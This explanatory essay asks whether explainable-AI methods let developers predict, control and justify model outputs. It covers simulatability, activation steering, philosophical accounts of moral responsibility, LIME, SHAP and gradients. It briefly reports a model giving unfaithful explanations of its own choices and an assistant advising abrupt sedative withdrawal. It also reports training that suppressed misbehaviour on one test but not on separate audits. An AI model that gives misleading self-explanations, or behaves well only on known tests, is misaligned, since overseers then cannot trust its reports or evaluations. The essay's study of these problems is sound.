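# Whether explainable AI methods let developers predict, control and justify what their models do

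## What it means to predict, control and justify a model's output

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for finding out why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a method takes a model, usually with one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour, such as a list of the factors behind a refused loan or a map of part of the computation inside a language model. Developers want these accounts for debugging, regulators for checking compliance, and people affected by a decision for contesting it. Yao (2021) argued in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that the word "explanation" covers several different requests. Some people want to see the inner mechanism, while others want an output in terms they can understand, stable expectations about the model, or a reason why anyone should be using the model at all.

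These requests concern whether developers can predict what a model will do, control it, and justify what it did. Prediction and control also bear on blame, because philosophers commonly treat knowledge and control as conditions of moral responsibility.

### Why readable numbers do not explain an output

In a program written by hand, a person decides each step. If a bank's old lending program rejects everyone who earns less than a set amount, some line of code contains that rule, and the programmer who wrote it can usually say what it is for. Programmers don't make most of those decisions for a machine learning model. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Zednik explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, and the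 procedure then sets the parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output.

Developers can see all the numbers in a neural network. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to later units. Suppose the weight between two units is −0.37. That weight could have contributed to one applicant's refusal only if the first unit was active for her, which depends on the rest of her data and perhaps thousands of other weights. A developer can therefore know every weight and calculation and still be unable to say why the network gave this output and not another, a condition called opacity.

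Zednik doubts that studying a network's weights for longer would make it less opaque, because many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not line up with single parameters. A complete list of weights may therefore be the wrong kind of knowledge. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he also treats opacity as relative to a person. A bank teller, a refused applicant and an engineer each lack different knowledge, and a list of weights would help at most one of them.

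The largest models have the same problem on a far greater scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers." According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs for a given input. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues recently found, however, that frontier language models can interpret and even modify a model's raw weights when given them as plain text, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. But that text has to fit into the other model's input, which rules out models anywhere near the size of a commercial assistant.

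### A refused loan and a piece of bad advice

In the first of two cases, which follows an example from Zednik, a bank trains a model on records of past applicants' income, date of birth, home address and loan repayment. The model gives a new applicant a high risk score, 0.794, and the bank refuses her the loan. The applicant wants to know why. An examiner wants to know whether the model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with risk. If it has, the developers will have to remove the link.

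The second case is an assistant built on a large language model. A user writes that she has taken a prescribed sedative every night for a year and wants to come off it. The assistant congratulates her and tells her to stop tonight, although abrupt withdrawal from some sedatives can cause seizures. The assistant's input and output are both free text, and nobody can list everything users might ask. The credit model takes a few inputs and outputs one number, so a method that works well on it may be of little use to the assistant's developers.

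### Three abilities and three tests

Prediction is a developer's ability to say what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. The obvious test is to give people or other models an explanation, have them predict the model's outputs, and count how often they are right, a measure researchers call simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the forecaster predicts the output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which the forecaster sees an input, its output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. The counterfactual version is closer to what a loan applicant wants when she asks whether the bank would have said yes if she earned a little more.

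A raw score on either version means little without a baseline, because a good forecaster may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as forecasters and, in one condition, gave them only a description of a classification task and the class names. On test sets where the explained model was wrong half the time, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any explanation, apparently because they solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the explained model. Adding explanations changed their forecasts only slightly. Among other things, the paper recommends over-sampling the explained model's errors, since knowing the right answer does not help in those cases.

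Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build the baseline into the score:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If forecasters predict 80% of the credit model's decisions correctly without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have added 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.25. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative number means they misled forecasters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied language models' explanations of their own odd behaviour and mistakes. The untrained models' explanations did not help forecasters. After training, the explanations helped weak forecasters but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

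Control is the ability to change a chosen behaviour by deliberate intervention, with known effects on everything else the model does. The intervention might be retraining, a change to the data, a new instruction, or a direct change to the network's activations, which researchers call steering. A test of control therefore needs two scores, one for the intended change and one for side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how clearly a response expresses the intended concept, and how far the model has moved from its unaltered state in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and handling of harmful requests. On two small open models, no steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than a tailored prompt without causing worse side effects.

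*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored three open models on 67 behaviours and found that steering one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. If the company with the sedative problem steers its assistant to be careful about medication, the assistant might also become useless to someone asking about a sore throat.

The change also has to hold on inputs that played no part in making it. In 2026 Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in a misbehaviour test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the test result would have concluded that the problem was solved. The training also made the test much less useful as a warning of misbehaviour.

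Justifying an output means giving reasons that show the output, or the decision to rely on it, to be right or acceptable. No formula scores a justification, but it fails if its reasons don't hold up against an objector who knows the facts of the case, understands the model as well as anyone does, and has every motive to find fault. If a bank tells a loan applicant that her income is too low for the sum she requested, she may accept that, or reply that the bank counted only one of her two jobs. If the bank cites her postcode, she will ask what her neighbours' debts have to do with her. The fact that people there default more often may accurately explain why her risk score was high, but her objection still stands, because explaining an output doesn't necessarily justify it.

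Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to support decisions must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so that they can contest it (*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, 2026). To be useful for this, an explanation has to give reasons that people can dispute.

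### How the abilities come apart

An office worker who knows that her colleague rejects any proposal he receives on a Friday afternoon can predict his decisions almost perfectly, but she can't change them and wouldn't defend them. Human minds are often inscrutable, and people depend on one another anyway. Some AI experts dismiss the black-box problem for this reason, Fortune (2025) reported, but much of that dependence rests on predictions like hers, which don't show whether the Friday rejections are fair.

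Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. Anyone who knew this could predict the network's outputs from the weather, but couldn't use that knowledge to justify firing on a tank.

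A developer can control one aspect of a model's output without being able to predict much about the rest. For example, instructing an assistant to answer in French will make it do so, but this barely helps the developer predict what advice it will give.

People can also be justified in believing an output they could not have predicted. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart writes that it seems fair to call people justified in believing the next one. A biologist who could predict that structure herself would hardly need the model. Such a track record is a reason to rely on a model in general, but it does much less to justify a particular decision to the refused applicant, who can accept that the bank's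 model is right about most borrowers and still maintain that it is wrong about her.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal, while a global one covers the model's general behaviour. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) suggests that developers mostly need global explanations and that local ones better serve people subject to a decision. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though a developer investigating the sedative answer would start with a local explanation of it.

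Another distinction, which goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is between models that are readable by design and models that developers explain post hoc, using a separate method after training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the distinction that organises the field. The structure of a readable model, such as a short list of rules or a regression with few terms, is already the explanation. Because a post hoc explanation is produced separately, it can be wrong about the model in a way that a readable model's own rules cannot.

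An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. The model chose to keep going and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the principle it had cited, though sensible, had not determined its first choice.

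The methods fall into a few families:

- Attribution methods score each input feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output.
- Surrogate methods fit a simpler model, for instance a small decision tree, to the behaviour of a complicated one.
- Models readable by design make a separate explanation unnecessary, or nearly so.
- Counterfactual explanations name a small change to the input that would have flipped the output.
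- Influence methods look for the training examples that did most to produce an output.
- Probing and steering methods find directions in a network's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a tone, and push the activations along them.
- Mechanistic interpretability breaks a network down into internal features, meaning patterns of activation that appear to stand for something, and the circuits that connect them.
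- Self-explanations are what language models write about their own answers, including the chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

### Budding and Zednik's hypothesis

Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, propose which methods should help with prediction and which with control. They call a method top-down if it starts from behaviour, as a psychologist might: vary the inputs, observe the outputs, and build a simpler model that reproduces the pattern. LIME, an attribution method, does this in the neighbourhood of a single input, and tree extraction does it for the whole model. The simpler model can then predict the original's outputs, but the original may not work the same way inside. For example, the simpler model may indicate that pointy ears make the network classify an image as a cat, even though the network has no representation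 of pointy ears. A developer who wants to control the output then has no pointy-ear component to adjust.

Bottom-up methods start from a model's parts, as a neuroscientist might. Feature optimisation, for example, generates the artificial image that most strongly activates a chosen unit, and researchers have used it to find units that respond to curves, and circuits that respond to dog heads. A developer could suppress such a unit and see what changes. But a unit that responds to pointy ears may play no causal part in classifying an image as a cat, and studying a few units at a time does little to show how the whole network will behave in the world. On Budding and Zednik's account, bottom-up methods may therefore help developers intervene inside the model but rarely let them predict its overall behaviour, whereas top-down methods allow prediction but rarely support such interventions.

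In 2024 Budding and Zednik allowed for two possible exceptions, mechanistic interpretability and causal abstraction analysis. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers traced a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input to components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. Disabling those components sharply reduced the ability. In causal abstraction analysis, researchers write down a simple causal model of the task (to add three numbers, first add two, then add the third), search the network for parts that play the same roles, and check that interventions on both have matching effects. Budding and Zednik left open whether either method would scale to large models, and they warned that altering one part of a model might disrupt others.

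Budding and Zednik's division is best treated as a hypothesis, because it rests on an argument about how the methods work, illustrated by one or two methods on each side, rather than on a measured comparison. Its claim about control covers only interventions inside the model. If an extracted tree reveals that place of birth drives refusals, the bank's developers can delete that column and retrain without editing any unit directly, although home address may carry some of the same information. Yang and colleagues' result about prompts also suggests that access to a model's insides does not guarantee better control. The division leaves out justification too, because Budding and Zednik tie trust to describing and controlling behaviour, and a bank could do both and still owe the applicant a reason. The claims about prediction and control can still be tested. They would be weakened if surrogates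 regularly led developers to the internal parts they needed to change, or if a catalogue of circuits helped developers predict an assistant's answers to new questions.

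## What moral responsibility requires developers to know

If the assistant's advice puts the sedative user in hospital, her family may blame the assistant's developers. Whether that is fair depends on what the developers could do and what they knew. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually place on praise and blame. A person must have acted freely and with enough control over the action (the control condition), and must have been aware of the right things at the time (the epistemic condition).

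Control in this sense includes control over whether to release a model, as well as over how it behaves. A developer who does not know how to stop the assistant giving bad advice about sedatives may still be free to keep it off the market, and that freedom could be enough to make her responsible for releasing it.

### What a person has to be aware of

In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, it seems he must have been aware of what he was doing, its consequences, its moral significance and his alternatives.

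If John mistakes the button for a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill with someone on it. Similarly, the developers of the bank's credit model know that they are releasing a model but may not know that it marks down applicants born abroad.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences of an action to be responsible for them. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about the specific kind of event that happened, so John is responsible only if he thought that Mary might break her arm. Others think he only needed to expect that someone would get hurt. The disagreement matters a lot for developers, who often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing any particular instance of it.

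Awareness of moral significance can mean believing that an act is wrong, or only being aware of the features that make it wrong. Suppose a developer knows that her model gives people lower scores if they were born abroad, and thinks this is merely good statistics. Zimmerman would excuse her if she is not to blame for her moral mistake. On Matthew Talbert's view, she may still be to blame, because her action can express the judgement that these people's interests do not matter.

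Neil Levy argues that blaming someone is appropriate only if she believed she had alternatives. On this view, a developer would have an excuse if she sincerely thought that every usable credit model had the same flaw and that the bank had to use one. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, arguing that someone who believes she has no alternatives can still be to blame, provided that the belief does not interfere with her deliberation.

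None of this awareness has to amount to knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man has too little evidence to know that the powder is arsenic, but he is as much to blame as if he had known. Similarly, a developer who correctly believes that her model discriminates could not excuse herself by saying that her only evidence came from an unreliable attribution method.

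### The skipped test

Suppose one of the assistant's developers skips a test of its advice on coming off medication, and so releases the assistant without knowing about the sedative answer. Her ignorance might excuse her, but it might also be her own fault.

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker who strays onto private land. The walker is to blame if the boundary was well marked and he carelessly missed the signs, but not if he looked out for signs and still missed them. He could have checked the property records before setting out, but ordinary prudence does not require that. Similarly, nobody can expect the developer to have tried every question that users might ask. Her ignorance is her fault only if she owed the assistant's users a test like this one.

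Even then, on Rosen's and Zimmerman's view, she may not be to blame. They argue roughly as follows. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so blame for ignorance has to come from an earlier act or omission that led to it, such as skipping a test. She is to blame for skipping the test only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if she is to blame for not knowing. The chain stops only at an akratic act, in which someone does what she believes, all things considered, she should not do.

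If the developer knew that she ought to run the test and skipped it to meet a deadline, she is to blame for skipping it and therefore for the resulting harm. If she sincerely thought that good scores on general safety tests made it unnecessary, she is not to blame, unless that belief resulted from an earlier failure that she knew was wrong. Rosen later added that nobody can confidently identify an akratic act, one done against the agent's own better judgement, and that people should therefore suspend judgement about blame. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, finds this exaggerated, because he says he often knows while eating a heaped bowl of ice cream that he shouldn't be. If a developer writes to a colleague that they really ought to run the test first, and then skips it, the message is even better evidence of an akratic act.

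FitzPatrick also rejects the claim that people are to blame only if their wrongdoing traces back to something they did knowing it was wrong. He considers ignorance culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better, given her abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. On this view, the developer who dismissed the test out of overconfidence is to blame even if she never suspected she was doing wrong. Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect an overconfident person to check, because she sees no reason to. This objection seems weaker for developers than for people in general, because a developer knows that her job includes looking for faults in her own work.

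Other philosophers think a person can be to blame for forgetting something even if no vice caused the lapse. In George Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a long dispute there, forgets the dog, and returns to find it unconscious. She did not knowingly do anything wrong and bore the dog no ill will, yet she seems to be to blame, because she could and should have remembered. On this view, a developer who forgot the test in a hectic week is also to blame.

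Alexander Guerrero's position may fit software releases best. He argues that someone who acts while unsure whether the act is permissible can be to blame, even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault. Developers who release a system that answers free text usually have some suspicion that it will say something harmful. They can have taken a risk with people's health without foreseeing the sedative answer.

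### Matthias's responsibility gap

Both sides of this dispute assume that someone could have found out. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn, often nobody could have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
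2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator can tell from the manual what the machine will do, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. The makers of a learning machine do not write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot check what it has learned for errors.
4. A machine that goes on learning in use takes its behaviour partly from its surroundings, and it makes mistakes as part of learning.
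5. Often no person can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
6. In a growing class of cases, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what the machine does well enough to be fairly held responsible for it.
7. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do their work. It therefore faces a responsibility gap, in which machines cause harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

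One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep waiting times to a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after release. If the bank's credit model stays fixed once trained, its developers can test the same model that applicants will face, and step 4 does not apply. Step 3 is also weaker than it was in 2004, when Matthias wrote that people could find out what a neural network had stored only by testing its behaviour. Researchers have since traced some abilities of language models to particular components. Step 6 concerns what the machine does on a particular occasion, and Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer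 might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that he described only one gap out of at least four:

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as in a crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
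- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap affects officials, who owe citizens an explanation. When a government relies on software from a private contractor, the people who effectively make the decisions may be out of the public's reach.
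- An active responsibility gap concerns harm that has not happened yet. Engineers and managers may not see that preventing it is their duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to do so.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. Better prediction and control would help most with culpability. They would do much less for the doctor's patient, who wants reasons, or for a manager who thinks she isn't responsible for how her product affects its users.

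### From the epistemic condition to explanations

If people lack responsibility for a decision because they lack awareness, explanations might restore that responsibility. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument using the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who receives recommendations from a hiring system and makes the final decision himself. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so Herbert has good reason to rely on it, and he rejects her.

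Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so by the epistemic condition he is not responsible for discriminating. An explanation could change that. If it shows that April's race and sex lowered her ranking, he knows that following the ranking would mean discriminating against her. If it cites her college, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the college is a historically Black one and check how the system ranks similar candidates.

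In a fuller version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among the top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that when he disagrees with the system and his own reasons are not conclusive, he can often be directly responsible for the decision only if he has a suitable explanation, preferably one that gives reasons.

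This argument concerns the person who uses a recommendation. The developers of the hiring system never see April's application, so they cannot overrule its recommendation about her. Baum and colleagues doubt that developers are usually responsible for such outputs. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when unusual features of a case combine. If the developers have built the least biased system possible, they seem to have done nothing wrong, even though it will still treat some people unfairly.

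The argument can still extend to developers if it starts from their own decision to release the system. Just as Herbert can reject April without knowing that he is discriminating, developers can release a hiring system without knowing that it discriminates. Anything that lets them find this out before release helps to satisfy the epistemic condition. An explanation of the system's general behaviour might do so, but an explanation of April's ranking alone would come too late.

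The extended argument is weaker than the original, however, because developers have other ways of finding out whether a system discriminates. They could compare rejection rates for Black women with those for other applicants, which could reveal discrimination without revealing its cause. But Baum and colleagues point out that developers often can't make such comparisons because they have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. In that case, an explanation that reveals heavy reliance on postcodes would be more useful.

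### Beckers's formal definition

Awareness comes in degrees, and most developers know something about how often their models fail. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility in terms of such probabilities. He wrote the definition for AI systems as agents and simply assumes that the agent has control over its action. For developers this has to be checked case by case, since an engineer who follows orders may have little say over a release. With that proviso, the definition carries over easily. An agent who performs action a is responsible for outcome o if two conditions hold:

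- Causal condition: a caused o.
- Epistemic condition: the agent had an alternative action b for which either
  - Pr(o if a) > Pr(o if b), or
  - Pr(o if a) = Pr(o if b), and Pr(a causes o) > Pr(b causes o).

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates before acting. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it meets two requirements. It must have been a needed part of a set of conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also have been an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

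The second option in the epistemic condition covers cases like a firing squad. A soldier who is certain that the others will shoot cannot lower the chance of the prisoner's death, but he can lower the chance that he causes it. If he shoots anyway and his bullet kills the prisoner, he is responsible.

The definition uses the agent's own probabilities, so it can excuse ignorance. A developer who honestly sees no connection between the skipped test and anyone's safety believes that skipping it makes neither the harm nor her causing it more likely. Under this definition, she is not responsible for the harm, however careless she was. Philosophers who hold her responsible because she should have known would have to replace her probabilities with those of a reasonably careful developer.

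Beckers also measures how responsible an agent is. Call b the alternative that makes the outcome least likely and, if several tie, the one among them least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is then

d = [Pr(o if a) − Pr(o if b)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(b causes o))

where α is the weight given to causing the outcome oneself. If the agent is not responsible at all, d is zero.

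### A model that errs in 2% of cases

Suppose a developer releases the bank's credit model knowing that it wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, but not which ones. The bank receives 10,000 applications a year, so she expects about 200 wrongful refusals. Her one alternative was to work on the model for another month, which would have reduced the rate to 1%, or about 100 refusals, with everything else unchanged.

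Suppose the release caused the model to wrongly refuse one applicant. The developer believed the chance of this outcome was 0.02 with the release and 0.01 with the extra month. The epistemic condition therefore holds, even though the developer had never heard of the applicant. With α set to zero for simplicity, the developer's degree of responsibility for this refusal is 0.01.

Her degree of responsibility depends greatly on the outcome in question. If the errors are independent, the model was practically certain to wrongly refuse somebody, even with the extra month, so her degree of responsibility for there being any wrongful refusals is practically zero. But the chance of more than 150 wrongful refusals was above 0.999 with the release and below 0.00001 with the extra month, so her degree of responsibility for that outcome is almost 1.

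With these numbers, we can separate two things for which people might hold her responsible. One is accepting the risk. She knew the error rate, she knew what a wrongful refusal does to people, and she had an alternative, so her ignorance of individual cases is no excuse. She is also to blame if accepting the risk was wrong, which depends on matters such as what a month's delay would have cost and how often the bank's old method went wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggest that society may tolerate failures for which no one is culpable if their rate is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is far from clear how to set reasonable standards of care for AI. This developer would fail Simpson and Müller's test anyway, because she could have reached 1%.

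The other is the particular error. Matthias holds that a statistical fact about a machine's reliability does not help settle who is responsible for a given mistake. If responsibility requires exact foresight, the developer probably did not foresee this refusal, since she had no belief about this applicant, but if general foresight is enough, she did. Zimmerman thinks which standard applies makes no difference to how much blame she deserves, because even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person incurs by deciding to act wrongly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*). On his view, she would be equally blameworthy whether the model happened to make 190 errors or 210.

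The refused applicant may care less about blame than about having someone who must answer to her. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people who deploy AI agents must answer for what the agents do, even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They also argue that people should put off deploying a system that nobody can properly oversee. If a similar argument applies to the credit model's developer, she owes the applicant an account of the decision even if releasing the model was reasonable.

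A developer can know what kinds of error a model makes, which is more than knowing its overall error rate but less than knowing which individual outputs are wrong. Say that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were born abroad, and that they receive 150 of the 200 wrongful refusals. The model then wrongly refuses 15% of applicants born abroad and about 0.6% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, and the developer still cannot name anyone the model will wrongly refuse. But if she knows this pattern, she knows that she is releasing a model that discriminates, and she can no longer defend the release by citing the overall rate.

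Developers can act on knowledge of which kinds of mistake a system tends to make. Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely, even though this meant more false alarms. They could not say which patients it would misdiagnose, but they chose which kind of mistake it would mostly make. Responsibility doesn't usually seem to require developers to know single outputs, but it often requires them to know more than an overall error rate.

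### Knowledge spread over an organisation

The discussion so far has assumed that a single developer knows the relevant facts and makes the decision. In a large company, the person who decides is seldom the one who knows the facts. One engineer at the bank knows that repayment records for immigrants are often incomplete. Another knows that the model treats gaps in the record as a sign of risk. A lawyer knows discrimination law, and an executive who knows none of this approves the release. Together they know enough to see that the model discriminates against immigrants, but none of them has realized that it does.

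Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. According to Baum and colleagues, when many people contributed to a harm, it can be hard to find out who is responsible, and sometimes nobody may be. In the bank's case, different people meet the epistemic condition and the control condition, because the engineers are aware of the problem but the executive has the power to act on it. An explanation method that reveals the problem to an engineer does not make the executive aware of it.

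The employees' duties to one another therefore matter more than they would for one person working alone. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, nobody is to blame unless somebody knowingly failed to ask a question or pass something on. An engineer who told no one about the gaps in the records because she honestly thought they were someone else's concern would have an excuse. On views like FitzPatrick's or Sher's, whether she is to blame depends on whether she could reasonably have been expected to realise that the gaps mattered, and so partly on how the bank organises the work. If no one shows the engineers how the model uses their data, it is harder to say that they should have known. The bank's managers may then be to blame for the arrangement, if they could have foreseen what it would hide. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that engineers may be unsure whether they are acting as scientists, technicians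 or business people, and so unsure what they should be looking out for.

Someone who signs off on a release may also say that it would have gone ahead without her. Beckers's example of a firing squad suggests a reply. Even if she thinks harm is equally likely whether or not she signs, refusing would still lower the chance that she causes it. If she signs and her signature is one of the causes, she is responsible, though perhaps only to a small degree.

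### What each account demands

- On Rosen's and Zimmerman's account, a developer must at some point have been aware enough of what she was doing to believe it wrong, and free to do otherwise. She is to blame only where she could not have justified the act to herself.
- FitzPatrick requires the prediction that she could reasonably have achieved with her abilities and opportunities, and control over how carefully she inquires. To justify her ignorance, she has to show that it did not come from a vice such as overconfidence.
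- Sher requires only that she could and should have been aware of the danger. He drops the control condition altogether, and being busy does not justify her lapse.
- For Matthias, responsibility for what a machine does requires being able to predict and control its behaviour on the occasion in question. He sets no separate requirement of justification.
- Santoni de Sio and Mecacci link culpability to prediction and control. Accountability, moral or public, requires justification, and active responsibility requires the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm.
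- Baum and colleagues require that the user of a recommendation can tell what she would be doing by following it, has the power to reject it, and has access to reasons that she can weigh against her own. Extended to developers, the argument requires knowledge of the model's general patterns and the power to withhold or change it.
- Beckers requires estimates of how likely an outcome is under each available action, and assumes control. His definition includes no requirement of justification, because he treats responsibility as something to establish before anyone asks about blame.

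## Scores for each part of the input: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

Attribution methods try to show how much each input feature contributed to a model's output by giving it a score. If a bank refuses an applicant, for example, her home address might get a large positive score for risk, her income a smaller one, and her date of birth a score near zero. What a score means, and what a developer may conclude from it, depends on how the method calculates it.

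### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a classifier decides that a message comes from a forum about atheism. LIME then works as follows:

1. It treats the message as a list of words, each either present or absent. For a photograph, it uses patches of similar pixels instead.
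2. It makes thousands of copies of the message, each missing a random selection of words.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives a copy more weight the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model that uses only a few words, say ten, and reports their coefficients as scores.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

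Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internal workings. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They also described cases where it must fail. If a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. If the classifier's output changes direction sharply close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, although a poor fit gives the developer some warning.

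Coefficients can also mislead when features are correlated, as home address and place of birth often are. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this happens even in ordinary linear models, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them to score input features and called the result SHAP.

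Imagine revealing facts about the loan applicant one at a time. Before anyone knows anything about her, the best guess at her risk score is the average for all applicants, say 0.300. Her address might raise the guess to 0.650, her income might raise it again to 0.850, and her date of birth would then bring it down to her actual score, 0.794. A different order might give different steps, because the effect of an address can depend on income. A feature's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

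φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The last bracket is the change in that output when feature i is added to S, and the factor before it is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

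The applicant's scores must add up to 0.494, the difference between her risk score and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have this property and two others. A missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With twenty features, there are about half a million sets S for each feature, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of sets. One such method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a particular choice of weights.

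Most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so the software must fill in the features it has not yet revealed. Suppose the credit model uses home address but ignores place of birth, and one district houses all the applicants born abroad and nobody else. One version of SHAP fills the gaps with values that usually accompany the known features. Being born abroad then reveals an applicant's district, so place of birth gets half the credit that address would otherwise get, even though the model ignores it. Another version fills the gaps with values from applicants picked at random. Place of birth then scores zero, but the software must run the model on people unlike any real applicant. An examiner looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the first version because it flags place of birth, while a developer who wants to know which features the model uses needs the second.

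### Gradients

The gradient of a neural network's output measures how fast the output would change if each input number rose slightly. Developers can calculate it for every pixel of an image at once and often display the resulting scores as a heat map called a saliency map. With text, the network turns each word into a list of numbers, so developers combine the scores for those numbers into one score per word.

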